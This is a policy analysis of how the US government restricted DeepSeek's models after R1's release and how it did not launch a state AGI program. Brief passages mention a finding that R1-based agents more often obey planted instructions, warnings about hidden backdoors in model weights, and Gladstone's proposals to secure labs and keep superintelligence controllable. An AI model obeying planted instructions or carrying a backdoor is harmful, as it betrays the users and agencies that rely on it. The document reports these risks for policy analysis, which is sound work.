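The chip controls tightened and loosened with the trade talks, but the bans on using DeepSeek's products only widened. The first agencies blocked DeepSeek within days of the selloff, and an order banning it across the civilian government came a year and a half after R1's release. Private companies and individuals in the United States can still use it.

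The dangers of DeepSeek's models depend on how people use them. The app and website send every question to servers in China, but anyone who downloads the open weights can run the model on a computer in the United States without sending anything to China. The early bans dealt almost entirely with the app. The 2026 order probably covers the weights as well, and most of the disagreement is about that.

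### Eight days to the first block

The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, the day after the selloff, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Pentagon employees had already used the service on their work computers for at least two days. Some could still reach it after the blocking began, according to HS Today's *Pentagon Scrambles to Block Deepseek After Employees Connect to Chinese Servers*, which cites a Bloomberg report.

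Other government bodies restricted DeepSeek the same week. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a notice from around 30 January in which the House's chief administrative officer told congressional offices not to install DeepSeek on official phones, computers or tablets, and warned that attackers were already using it to spread malicious software. On 31 January NASA's chief AI officer barred staff from using DeepSeek with the agency's data or on its devices and networks. The Navy also banned it.

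By mid-March the Commerce Department had sent its staff a mass email telling them not to download, view or open any app or website connected with DeepSeek. Virginia, Texas and New York had banned the model on state devices, according to Finansavisen's *Amerikanske myndigheter frykter kinesisk AI* (2025), a Norwegian account of a Reuters report. An agency can decide what its employees may install without a new law, and it loses little by banning a chatbot its staff had only recently heard of.

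South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries also blocked DeepSeek in February 2025, and Australia and Taiwan restricted it on government systems. None of these countries was racing China to build the best model, so their bans suggest that the common worry was where the data went. The American agencies gave much the same reasons for their own bans.

In March 2025 the White House was close to banning downloads of the DeepSeek app on government devices, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in E15's *Trump zvažuje zákaz čínského DeepSeek pro úředníky*. It was also discussing two broader steps: removing DeepSeek from American app stores and stopping American cloud companies from offering its models to customers. A rule similar to the device ban came 16 months later, but the two broader steps were never adopted.

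### Bills that stalled

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, both of the House Intelligence Committee, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in February 2025. In early March they urged governors to ban the app, arguing that its users were unknowingly handing contracts, documents and financial records to the Chinese Communist Party. A group of 21 state attorneys general asked Congress to legislate. The bill did not advance, and few officials urgently needed it because agencies and states had already done much of what it proposed.

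Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed much broader restrictions. According to the Russian technology site CNews, his Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have banned exports of AI technology, including chips, to China and imports of Chinese AI technology and intellectual property, with harsh penalties. On a plain reading, downloading R1's weights is an import of Chinese AI technology, so the bill could have applied to a student who downloaded the model to a laptop. It did not become law either.

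The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from House China committee chairman Moolenaar, falls between the two in scope. It would ban the AI models of all foreign adversaries from federal systems. It had apparently not passed by 19 October 2026, when Moolenaar used the phrase "if passed" about it in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The bill that did advance, in September 2026, is softer. It would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

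### The House committee's case against DeepSeek

Moolenaar's committee published its report on DeepSeek on 16 April 2025, with support from both parties. The report called the company a "profound threat" to national security, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). It opens with an estimate that the American lead over China was probably about three months, rather than the 18 often cited, according to HS Today's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. Release and training dates support a lead of two to eight months, which puts the committee's estimate near the low end.

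The committee made four main charges:

- Data. DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a firm that the US government lists as a Chinese military company.
- Censorship. DeepSeek covertly alters its answers to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
- Copying. It is "highly likely" that DeepSeek distilled American models unlawfully.
- Chips. DeepSeek appeared to use tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that Washington restricts.

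The charge about censorship has held up best, since CAISI later measured the effect. The charge about data has stronger support for what could happen than for what had happened. DeepSeek's own terms put user data on Chinese servers under Chinese law, which obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. The committee's statement, quoted by CyberScoop, that the app "can function as an open-source intelligence asset" describes a capability. That capability is a good reason to keep the app off Pentagon computers, even if Chinese intelligence has never read a user's chats.

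The chip evidence doesn't fully support the report's title, which accuses DeepSeek of "subverting" export controls. DeepSeek could legally buy H800s until October 2023 and H20s until a week before the report came out, so a count of chips that were restricted by April 2025 doesn't show how many it obtained illegally.

The committee was about as alarmed over R1 itself as any official body became. It thought the American lead had nearly vanished and that a hostile state controlled the company that had closed the gap, but it did not ask the government to build anything like AGI.

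### The rules that officials blocked

In the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its power over technology supply chains against Chinese open models. Because that power covers private transactions, the rules could have gone much further than any device ban. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked them. This account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Axios. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) relays it in the state-run Global Times, which has an interest in showing Washington as divided. Still, the account is consistent with other evidence. In the same months the administration was promising Nvidia licenses to sell H20s in China, and the president had called cheap Chinese AI a positive development.

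Congress passed its first restriction on DeepSeek in December 2025, as part of the annual defense legislation. The law limited the use of DeepSeek in intelligence and national security systems, according to Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026), a Turkish account that draws on TechCrunch. The restriction met little resistance. A leak from these systems would do the most damage, and no American company was earning much by selling DeepSeek to the intelligence agencies.

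### The Homeland Security order

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the broadest ban, Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, on 24 July 2026. (One news report dates his letter to 26 June.) The department made it public on 19 October, almost three months after it took effect. Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of an earlier ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and gives the government a standing procedure for such cases. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* describes how it works:

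1. The Federal Acquisition Security Council investigates a supplier. An official from the White House budget office chairs it, and its members come from the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce, the intelligence director's office and the government's purchasing agency.
2. The council recommends that agencies stop buying the supplier's products, remove the ones they have, or both. It notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to respond.
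3. Three officials decide separately: the secretary of homeland security for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for the military and the director of national intelligence for the spy agencies. Each can adopt the recommendation, change it or reject it.
4. The supplier can appeal to a federal court in Washington within 60 days.

The procedure that eventually produced the government-wide ban was already law when R1 came out, but the government had never issued an order under it. The first order came in September 2025, almost seven years after the procedure became law. It was against the Swiss software company Acronis and covered only the intelligence agencies.

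The order was a late response to DeepSeek, although Mullin signed it a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that alarmed Washington again. The supplier's 30-day period means that the council must have made its recommendation before K3 appeared.

Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors". CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* lists his reasons, which include servers in China, laws that give the Chinese government wide access to company data, and the collection of account holders' personal details. Federal employees might also type something sensitive into a prompt. CyberScoop notes that some of these worries apply to American models too. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the department's order also said the models might contain malware and could produce biased or harmful content.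 None of these reasons concerns how capable the models were or how far China had caught up.

### What the order covers

Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and must remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. They must also remove third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) notes that this phrase is in the removal clause, while the purchasing clause refers only to DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products.

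Nobody is sure what the phrase means. It might cover only software that calls a DeepSeek model while it runs, or it might also cover any program for which a DeepSeek model once wrote some code, which would be very hard to trace. Users of model marketplaces such as OpenRouter may also not know which model answered them. Gabrielle Hempel of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the wording "raises some significant questions" about where software comes from.

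The hardest case is a contractor that runs DeepSeek's open weights on American servers, for example to sort documents for the Treasury. No prompts go to China, so the department's main argument does not apply. But the order contains no exemption for copies hosted in the United States, and Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, reads its general wording as covering them.

If its contract includes the standard supply-chain clause, the company would then have several duties, which the law firm Wiley sets out in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). It must make a reasonable inquiry into whether it or any subcontractor has used DeepSeek in the work or supplied it to the government, and report anything it finds within three business days. It may not use DeepSeek on civilian contracts from then on, but it can still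 use the model for its private customers.

Agencies can ask for an exception. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), a request must name the product, justify the exception by a critical mission or the national interest, and describe other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, approves or refuses requests in writing. Requests were due within 60 days of the order, or by 22 September counting from its July date. The public could not read the order until four weeks after that. Agencies presumably had their copies earlier, but a contractor that wanted an agency to ask on its behalf had probably missed the deadline.

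The order does not cover civilian agencies' national security systems. The War Department (as the administration calls the Defense Department) and the director of national intelligence have issued their own orders against DeepSeek without giving reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The civilian order is the broadest because of its language on third-party products.

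### Beijing's reply

Responding on 20 October, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China opposed "overstretching of the concept of national security" and would protect the rights of Chinese companies, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). She announced no countermeasure. DeepSeek did not immediately comment. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen four weeks later.

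The mild reply makes sense, since the order did DeepSeek almost no harm. Its models are mostly free to use, and many federal agencies had blocked them long before. Adding the company to the Entity List, which the administration declined to do, would have been a bigger provocation.

### Two chairmen and 12 recommendations

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published a joint report on Chinese open models on 20 November 2026, after spending seven months examining three American companies that use them. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models. The report doesn't show that any of this led to a cyberattack or a leak, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak.

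The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay billions to remove it. The comparison fits price better than removal, because replacing radio equipment on thousands of towers takes years, while a company that reaches a model over the internet can often switch by changing a few lines of code. Switching is harder for a company that has built its own model on a Chinese one, as Anysphere did, so its position is closer to that of the rural carriers.

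The 12 recommendations go well beyond DeepSeek. The chairmen want Washington to:

- ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and from purchases with federal cybersecurity grants
- set standards for tracing where a model came from, with an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product
- have CISA coordinate reports of AI-related cyber incidents, and set up an independent board to investigate the serious ones
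- punish unauthorized distillation and look into American firms that sell training data to Chinese labs
- launch a national initiative to build American open-weight models

The initiative would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to the best American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Nothing else in the history of these bans comes as close to a government project to build AI. It would fail the goal test for a state AGI program, though, because its purpose is to give companies a cheap American alternative to Chinese models. None of the 12 recommendations had become law when the report came out.

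### Do bans on downloadable models protect anything?

Moussouris accepts that there are good reasons to keep government systems off DeepSeek's app and servers. She objects to extending the ban to copies of the model hosted in the United States, because hosting it there removes most of the data risk. She is right about the data, so the argument for banning the weights has to rest on the model itself.

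The government's evidence for that argument is thin. Homeland Security supported its warning about malware in the models with research on DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate software. CAISI's finding that agents built on R1 were 12 times as likely to obey planted instructions is better evidence, since every copy of the weights has that weakness. Fist's warning about hidden backdoors also applies to a copy hosted in Virginia. A ban on DeepSeek agents with access to sensitive federal systems is therefore reasonable, but the same reasoning doesn't justify banning a program because its author once used R1 to write a function.

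Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, makes a similar complaint about the chairmen's report. The chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss the dangers of Chinese models, but Uren thinks this is true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all the model's output as untrusted and accepts only secure file formats. Uren worries more that American labs will lose the market because Chinese models are good enough and far cheaper.

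The price gap makes a wider ban expensive. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. In August 2026, 60 percent of the tokens that American users requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The chairmen think router data understates actual use because it misses companies that run models on their own machines. The data could also overstate the Chinese share, since developers who use a router are often looking for the lowest price.

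A ban costs federal agencies little, because they can afford American models, but it could cost private companies a lot. The chairmen conceded in a July letter to DoorDash, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, that companies have practical reasons to choose Chinese models, and they called for "appropriately tailored safeguards". The bans they propose cover only government work, grants and critical infrastructure.

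Pressure may reduce some of the use of Chinese models that the bans don't cover. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. It also has a commercial reason to switch, because its new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models.

### Why the narrow bans came first

| Binding act | Whom it binds | Time after R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon network block, 28 January 2025 | Defense staff | 8 days |
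| House notice, about 30 January 2025 | Congressional offices | 10 days |
| NASA memo, 31 January 2025 | NASA staff | 11 days |
| Commerce Department email and first state bans, by mid-March 2025 | Department staff and state employees | Within 8 weeks |
| Defense legislation, December 2025 | Intelligence and national security systems | 11 months |
| Homeland Security order, 24 July 2026 | Civilian agencies and their contractors | 18 months |

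The more people who had to agree to a restriction, the longer it took. One official could block a website on the Pentagon's network. The government-wide order needed an interagency council, a notice period and a cabinet secretary, under a law first used in September 2025. A rule for private companies needed the consent of White House officials who wanted light regulation, and they did not give it.

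Broader bans also hurt more people. A device ban costs an agency nothing, but a ban on the weights would raise American companies' costs and annoy Beijing during trade talks. In November 2026 the administration was considering a rule that would only make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says officials were considering this approach because they wanted to discourage their use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

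A growing sense of danger explains the sequence of bans less well. Officials made the main arguments about Chinese servers and Chinese law in the first weeks, and Mullin repeated them 18 months later. If fear had driven the bans, the committee that estimated the American lead at three months should have achieved more in 2025, when DeepSeek was the most talked-about AI company in the world.

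## Industrial policy: what was new after R1 and what was already planned

A state AGI program would require Washington to build something, whereas chip controls and device bans hold a rival back or keep its products out of American offices. The beginnings of such a program would most likely appear in industrial policy, meaning government action to build up a chosen industry through money, land, permits, purchases or ownership. The Trump administration did a lot of this in 2025, but much of it was under way before the selloff, and officials did not cite DeepSeek to justify any of the big measures.

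| Measure | Date in 2025 | Where it came from | Who pays | Who decides | Does it cite DeepSeek or Chinese open models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | 21 January | Company plans, with construction already under way | Companies and their investors | The companies | No |
| Executive Order 14179 | 23 January | Work during the presidential transition | No new money | The White House | No |
| AI Action Plan | 23 July | The January order; its authors wrote the text after R1 | Agencies, mostly from existing budgets | Agencies, with companies choosing what to build | Chinese models only as something to evaluate; DeepSeek never |
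| Data center permits order | 23 July | A Biden order of 14 January that also offered federal land | Mostly companies | Agencies choose sites and issue permits | No |
| Intel stake | 22 August | Chip subsidies that Congress approved in 2022 | The government, $8.9 billion | Intel's management | No |

### Stargate and the January order

Stargate was already planned when DeepSeek released R1, although Trump (2025) presented it a day later, in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*. At the same event, Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, said that he had promised Trump $100 billion of investment a month earlier, that Trump had told him to make it $200 billion, and that he had come back with $500 billion. Larry Ellison of Oracle said that ten data center buildings, each of half a million square feet, were already going up in Texas.

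Son spoke of spending $100 billion immediately, with a goal of $500 billion within four years. That is about $125 billion a year, more than Apollo's peak year would cost today. The aim was closer to AGI than anything the government has adopted. Son thought AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that the real goal was the superintelligence after it, while Sam Altman was glad that AGI would "get built here".

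But the money came from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund in Abu Dhabi, and those companies chose what to build. Trump offered emergency declarations to help them generate electricity. He called China "a competitor", said others were too, and said the investment would otherwise have gone there. So he was already describing AI as a contest with China six days before he first spoke publicly about DeepSeek.

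Two days after the Stargate event, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed agencies to undo actions they had taken under Biden's AI order that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance", and gave three White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It provided no new money and did not name China or DeepSeek.

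In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), recalls that his colleagues worked on the order before Trump took office and argued over whether to write another AI strategy at all. Because that work began before R1's release, R1 cannot have prompted the order.

### Federal land and faster permits

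On 14 January 2025, six days before R1's release, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites that companies could lease for large AI data centers. The companies would pay for construction and had to supply enough clean power to match their use. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records that Trump revoked this order on 23 July and replaced it with his own. He kept the offer of federal land, dropped the clean power condition and told agencies to speed up environmental reviews. His order also allowed for federal loans, grants and tax incentives for big projects, although it appropriated no money. The Energy Department had listed 16 possible sites in April, and it announced the four it had chosen the day after Trump signed his order.

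The action plan, released the same day as the order, covers the same ground. Its infrastructure chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for exempting routine data center work from full environmental review, putting all eligible projects on an existing fast track for permits, and considering a single nationwide water permit. The chapter does mention China, but in connection with electricity. It says China has expanded its power grid quickly while American capacity has stagnated since the 1970s.

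In an interview at CSIS, Gregory Allen pointed out that the space race had obvious milestones, such as putting a person in orbit, and asked Kratsios how the government would know whether it was building fast enough. Kratsios said he would track the time from permit application to the start of construction. A government trying to build AGI would presumably measure what its models could do.

### The government's share of Intel

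On 22 August 2025 the government agreed to buy about 10 percent of Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. Congress had already approved the money, which came from $5.7 billion in CHIPS and Science Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the military. Intel would have received most of it anyway, but now the government got shares in return.

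This involved the most direct federal spending of anything on the list. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, which limits how far it could use its one-tenth stake to steer the company.

R1 gave the government little reason to buy Intel shares, because DeepSeek had caught up through software and training methods, on chips that Nvidia designed. Trump's motives were older. He had complained on the night of the selloff that Biden's chip subsidies gave money to companies that already had plenty of it, and the action plan had promised taxpayers "a strong return on investment" from the same program a month before the Intel deal.

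### How the Action Plan treats China

The White House wrote *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in the six months after the selloff, so it is the best place to look for R1's influence. But the January order required the plan by 22 July, and Trump launched it on 23 July, so R1 explains neither why the plan exists nor when it appeared. Stratagem's newsletter essay *How America Stopped Directing AI Innovation* treats the plan as part of a "renewed fervor" that DeepSeek set off, but these dates don't support that.

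R1 could still have affected the contents of the AI Action Plan. The White House asked the public for ideas in February, when DeepSeek was widely covered in the news, and Kratsios said 10,000 responses came in. OpenAI warned about DeepSeek by name in its response. In April, Fist told Congress that he had drawn many of his proposals from the response submitted by his institute, IFP, which also published his testimony.

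Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser, signed the introduction. They extend the Sputnik analogy, declaring that the United States must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". But they want the government to "create the conditions where private-sector-led innovation can flourish", rather than to build something like NASA. Most of the 90 or so actions ask an agency to review a rule, publish a standard or bring companies together. The plan never mentions artificial general intelligence, so it fails both the goal test and the direction test.

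One item comes a little closer to state control. The Pentagon is to seek agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing in a national emergency. A DX rating would compel similar access, but these agreements would be contracts that apply only in a crisis.

DeepSeek's name appears nowhere in the plan, and Kratsios did not use it in his long interview a week later. Asked why the government wanted to sell foreign countries complete packages of American chips, models and applications, he talked about Huawei. In Trump's first term he had spent much of his time trying to persuade other governments to remove Huawei's network equipment, and failed with many because the United States had no convenient package to offer instead. He worried that governments would now run tax and health services on adapted versions of a rival's models. Cheap Chinese open models make that worry more urgent,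 so R1 may have strengthened an idea he already had.

Two smaller items look more like a direct response. The plan directs intelligence agencies and others to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. It also directs CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and to compare the abilities of American and adversary systems. Fist had asked for almost exactly this in April, and CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek two months after the plan came out. The result is modest, involving a few dozen experts at most.

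### Was the support for open models a reaction to R1?

America's AI Action Plan also calls for the United States to have "leading open models founded on American values". It argues that startups can adapt open models without depending on one supplier, businesses and governments can use them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and academics need them for experiments. It adds that open models have "geostrategic value", since they could become the world's standard in some kinds of business and research.

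Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open-source AI unexpected, given that some officials thought China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) also described the support as a surprise. *Open Source AI Becomes a Strategic Priority* (2025), a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, is subtitled "The Real DeepSeek Effect" and notes that China gave open models a prominent place in its own plan the same week.

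The case for an R1 effect rests mostly on timing and motive. Before 2025, Washington mainly asked whether open models were dangerous. After R1, officials also worried that the open models everyone built on would be Chinese. The word "geostrategic" makes little sense without a rival whose models might become the standard, and in July 2025 the only serious rivals were Chinese.

There is also a case that the policy would have come anyway. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) who helped write its response to the White House, points out in the Interconnects post *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that a Biden-era Commerce Department report was already much friendlier to open models than Biden's executive order. The venture capitalists around Trump also liked open models. Dean Ball, whom the interview series Statecraft calls the plan's "organizing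 author", had opposed a California AI bill in 2024 partly because he thought it would hurt open developers.

R1 most likely changed the argument for open models more than it changed people's minds about them. Supporters who had talked about startups and academic freedom could now talk about competition from China. Alibaba's Qwen also mattered. Lambert wrote that most American startups using open models used it, so the plan might have contained the same words even if investors had ignored DeepSeek.

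Whatever the cause, the commitment to open models was limited. America's AI Action Plan says that releasing a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer". It recommends a better market for renting computing power, more shared computing for researchers, a new federal research strategy and meetings to encourage small businesses to use open models. Lambert liked the direction but warned that if the government spreads computing power across the whole academic world, no university will have enough to train a strong model.

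### The American open models that followed

OpenAI's open-weight release looks most like a reaction to R1. Four days after the selloff, Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history on open models. In March 2025 he announced that it would release one, and in August it published two, called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. R1 is a much better explanation for them than the Action Plan, which came out two weeks before the models but four months after Altman's announcement.

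Taboga lists Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron alongside gpt-oss as signs that American companies responded to Chinese competition. Both Gemma and Nemotron began before R1, Gemma in February 2024, so at most R1 encouraged Google and Nvidia to do more of what they were already doing. Taboga's explanation for the releases doesn't depend on competition between countries. He compares them with Microsoft's decision to support the free operating system Linux on its cloud service. A company can give away one part of a product and earn money on the parts around it. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the open models, including Chinese models.

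Meta's Llama family had been the leading American line of open models, but Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. A week after Trump launched the plan, which encouraged open models, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, and the plan gave officials no way to change his mind.

The government did pay for one effort. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia announced $152 million over five years, $75 million of it from the government, for Ai2, Lambert's employer, to build fully open models for scientists. Lambert had been campaigning for what he called an "American DeepSeek", and this project is about the closest the government came to funding one. The federal money pays for a research tool and equals roughly 0.08 percent of a peak year of Apollo spending in today's terms.

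American companies did not win back the open market. Taboga estimates that the four leading American labs' closed models fell from 64 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model requests, in the week of R1's release to 23 percent in July 2026. Their traffic still grew almost fortyfold because total traffic grew more than a hundredfold. The remaining 77 percent includes American open models, but by August 2026 Chinese models accounted for most of Americans' open-weight use on OpenRouter.

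### The year after Sputnik and the year after R1

Within a year of Sputnik, the United States had ARPA, NASA and a law that put federal money into schools and universities. It created no comparable agency in the year after R1. The Commerce Department renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new work, and in November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission to apply AI to science in the Energy Department's laboratories. The 1958 education act authorized about $1 billion over four years, the same share of the economy as roughly $60 billion today. Trump's April 2025 order on AI in schools set up a task force and a student competition, and relied on money that agencies already had.

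The responses to Sputnik and DeepSeek differed most in research budgets. In *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, George Mason University economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that after Sputnik, the NSF's funding tripled in a year and grew more than tenfold by the end of the decade, while NASA's budget climbed to nearly 5 percent of all federal spending. After DeepSeek, Trump proposed cutting the NSF by 56 percent and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) by nearly 40 percent. Tariffs rose to levels last seen in the Great Depression, and foreign scientists were leaving or staying away. Tabarrok concluded that Sputnik "spurred investment and ambition", while DeepSeek "has sparked defensiveness and retreat".

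Tabarrok's comparison is right about the contrast but weaker on the cause. Nothing suggests that the administration wanted to cut the NIH because of R1. It had other reasons, including its fight with universities and its wish to shrink the government, and Tabarrok allows that some of these trends were older. The proposed cuts are evidence that R1 did not persuade the White House to spend more on science, but not that R1 caused a retreat. Lambert noted that AI was the only area of NSF grants that the proposal spared from major cuts, though it would still have cut funding for much of the mathematics and basic computing that future AI researchers study.

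The two periods also differ in length, since NASA's share of spending peaked in the mid-1960s, after Kennedy committed the country to the Moon, while Tabarrok was writing only months after R1. The fair comparison is with the NSF's early jump, and he is still right on that measure.

Congress then refused to go along. In early 2026 it gave the NSF about $8.75 billion, around 3 percent less than the year before, and raised the NIH's budget slightly. Tabarrok's charge is therefore only partly right. The country did not slash its science budget, although the administration had by then cancelled well over a thousand NSF grants. But there was nothing like the tripling that followed Sputnik, and no member of Congress managed to use R1 to secure one.

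### Company money and federal money

Tabarrok raised the main objection to his own argument. He wrote that big technology companies now spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the whole federal government does. The government was practically the only customer for a large rocket in 1957, but by 2025 private companies were paying for frontier AI themselves, and a president who wanted more of it could reasonably leave the work to them.

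The federal share of American research and development had been falling for decades. Stratagem puts it at 67 percent at its peak in 1964 and 19.5 percent in 2020. Federal research spending is now roughly $200 billion a year, about half of it for defense. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together reported spending about $260 billion on research and development in their 2025 financial years, though Amazon's figure of over $100 billion includes much of the cost of running its technology.

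Capital spending, mostly on data centers and the chips inside them, has grown much faster. Speaking with Kratsios in July 2025, Allen put the big companies' plans for that year at $320 billion, which he calculated was more than ten times NASA's budget. They spent about $410 billion. After the companies' first-quarter results in 2026, Tom's Hardware put the same four companies' plans for that year at about $725 billion, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised theirs. The 2026 plans amount to more than 2 percent of American GDP, around five times the share that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak, although some of the money goes to other countries and to ordinary cloud computing.

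These sums weaken the claim that America as a whole retreated, but they are much weaker evidence of a response to DeepSeek. The companies had planned huge increases before R1, and investors first reacted to it by betting that the companies would need fewer chips.

The companies and the NSF also spend their money on different things. At the planned 2026 rate, the four companies spend the equivalent of the NSF's annual budget in less than five days, but on buildings and processors that have to earn a return. The NSF pays for graduate students and for research with no obvious customer, including some of the early work on neural networks that these companies now depend on. A company that finds something valuable may also keep it secret, as OpenAI did with o1's reasoning. Lambert wanted open models for this reason, because he feared that academics would soon have plenty of computing power but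 only outdated models to study.

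## Proposals for a state AGI program and what the government set up instead

The Trump administration left frontier AI research to the companies, but some people disagreed. In the months after R1, three new proposals appeared for a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, but neither Congress nor the White House adopted any of them. By the end of 2026, the government had still created several bodies with grand names or an official interest in AGI, some of which could be mistaken for a state AGI program.

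### Three plans after R1

Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary director, linked R1 most directly to a state effort. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, he wrote that the race for AI justified a public-private mobilization "on the scale of the Manhattan Project". He wanted to preserve the lead of the advanced democracies as a group, not of the United States alone. He called R1 the predictable result of a Western policy failure and put much of the blame on the AI industry's "arrogance, shortsightedness, and greed". Most people who wanted a strong response in January 2025 had asked the government to help those companies.

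The most detailed plan came from Gladstone AI, a consulting firm that advises the US government on AI security. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), drew on a year of work and more than 100 interviews with people including AI researchers, former intelligence hackers, special forces operators and data center builders. The report came out in April 2025, so work on it must have started about nine months before R1's release. It cites R1 in footnotes as a sign that Chinese engineers were making real progress of their own.

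Their main worry was theft. They thought Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that the United States therefore had no lead to lose. If that is right, faster American research helps China as much as the United States, and a Manhattan Project that only sped up research would be a mistake. They proposed that the government first secure the American labs and delay China's progress, by methods that the published version largely blacks out, and only then push toward a superintelligence that people could control.

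Harris and Harris thought the Energy Department would probably have to own the project because it has experience with supercomputers, large power supplies and nuclear secrets. Most of the specialists they interviewed doubted that any department could run such fast-moving research day to day. The existing labs would therefore do the research in a public-private partnership, while officials oversaw the project, its security and its chain of command.

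The labs' investors would also pay most of the cost, in return for a share of the profits from any model the project could safely sell. Technology companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, close to a fifth of the federal discretionary budget, and a secure project would cost much more. The government would pay for security, control research and oversight, which earn investors nothing.

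Some of the security work would be cheap. Harris and Harris describe a $20,000 attack that could shut a multibillion-dollar facility for six months, and protecting against it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Other work would mean redesigning whole data centers, for example by moving the servers away from the walls so nobody outside could pick up stray signals from the hardware. They also looked to the rules for launching nuclear weapons for guidance on decisions about using the system, and asked how many people should have to approve a major decision independently.

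Much of this is hard to check because most of the interviewees are anonymous. Harris and Harris also value a Chinese pledge to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure at $275 billion, which looks inflated. That figure adjusts for lower prices in China, and at the exchange rate the pledge is worth about $137 billion. The adjustment makes sense for wages and construction, but much less for advanced chips, which aren't cheaper for Chinese buyers.

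The plan's largest political problem was funding. In a footnote, Harris and Harris wrote that Congress would probably not pay for the whole project until AI systems had shown abilities obviously like those of weapons of mass destruction, and that by then it would be too late to build a secure one. Like Aschenbrenner, they expected a frightening demonstration to change minds in Washington, but R1, a cheap Chinese model with good mathematics scores, was not that kind of demonstration.

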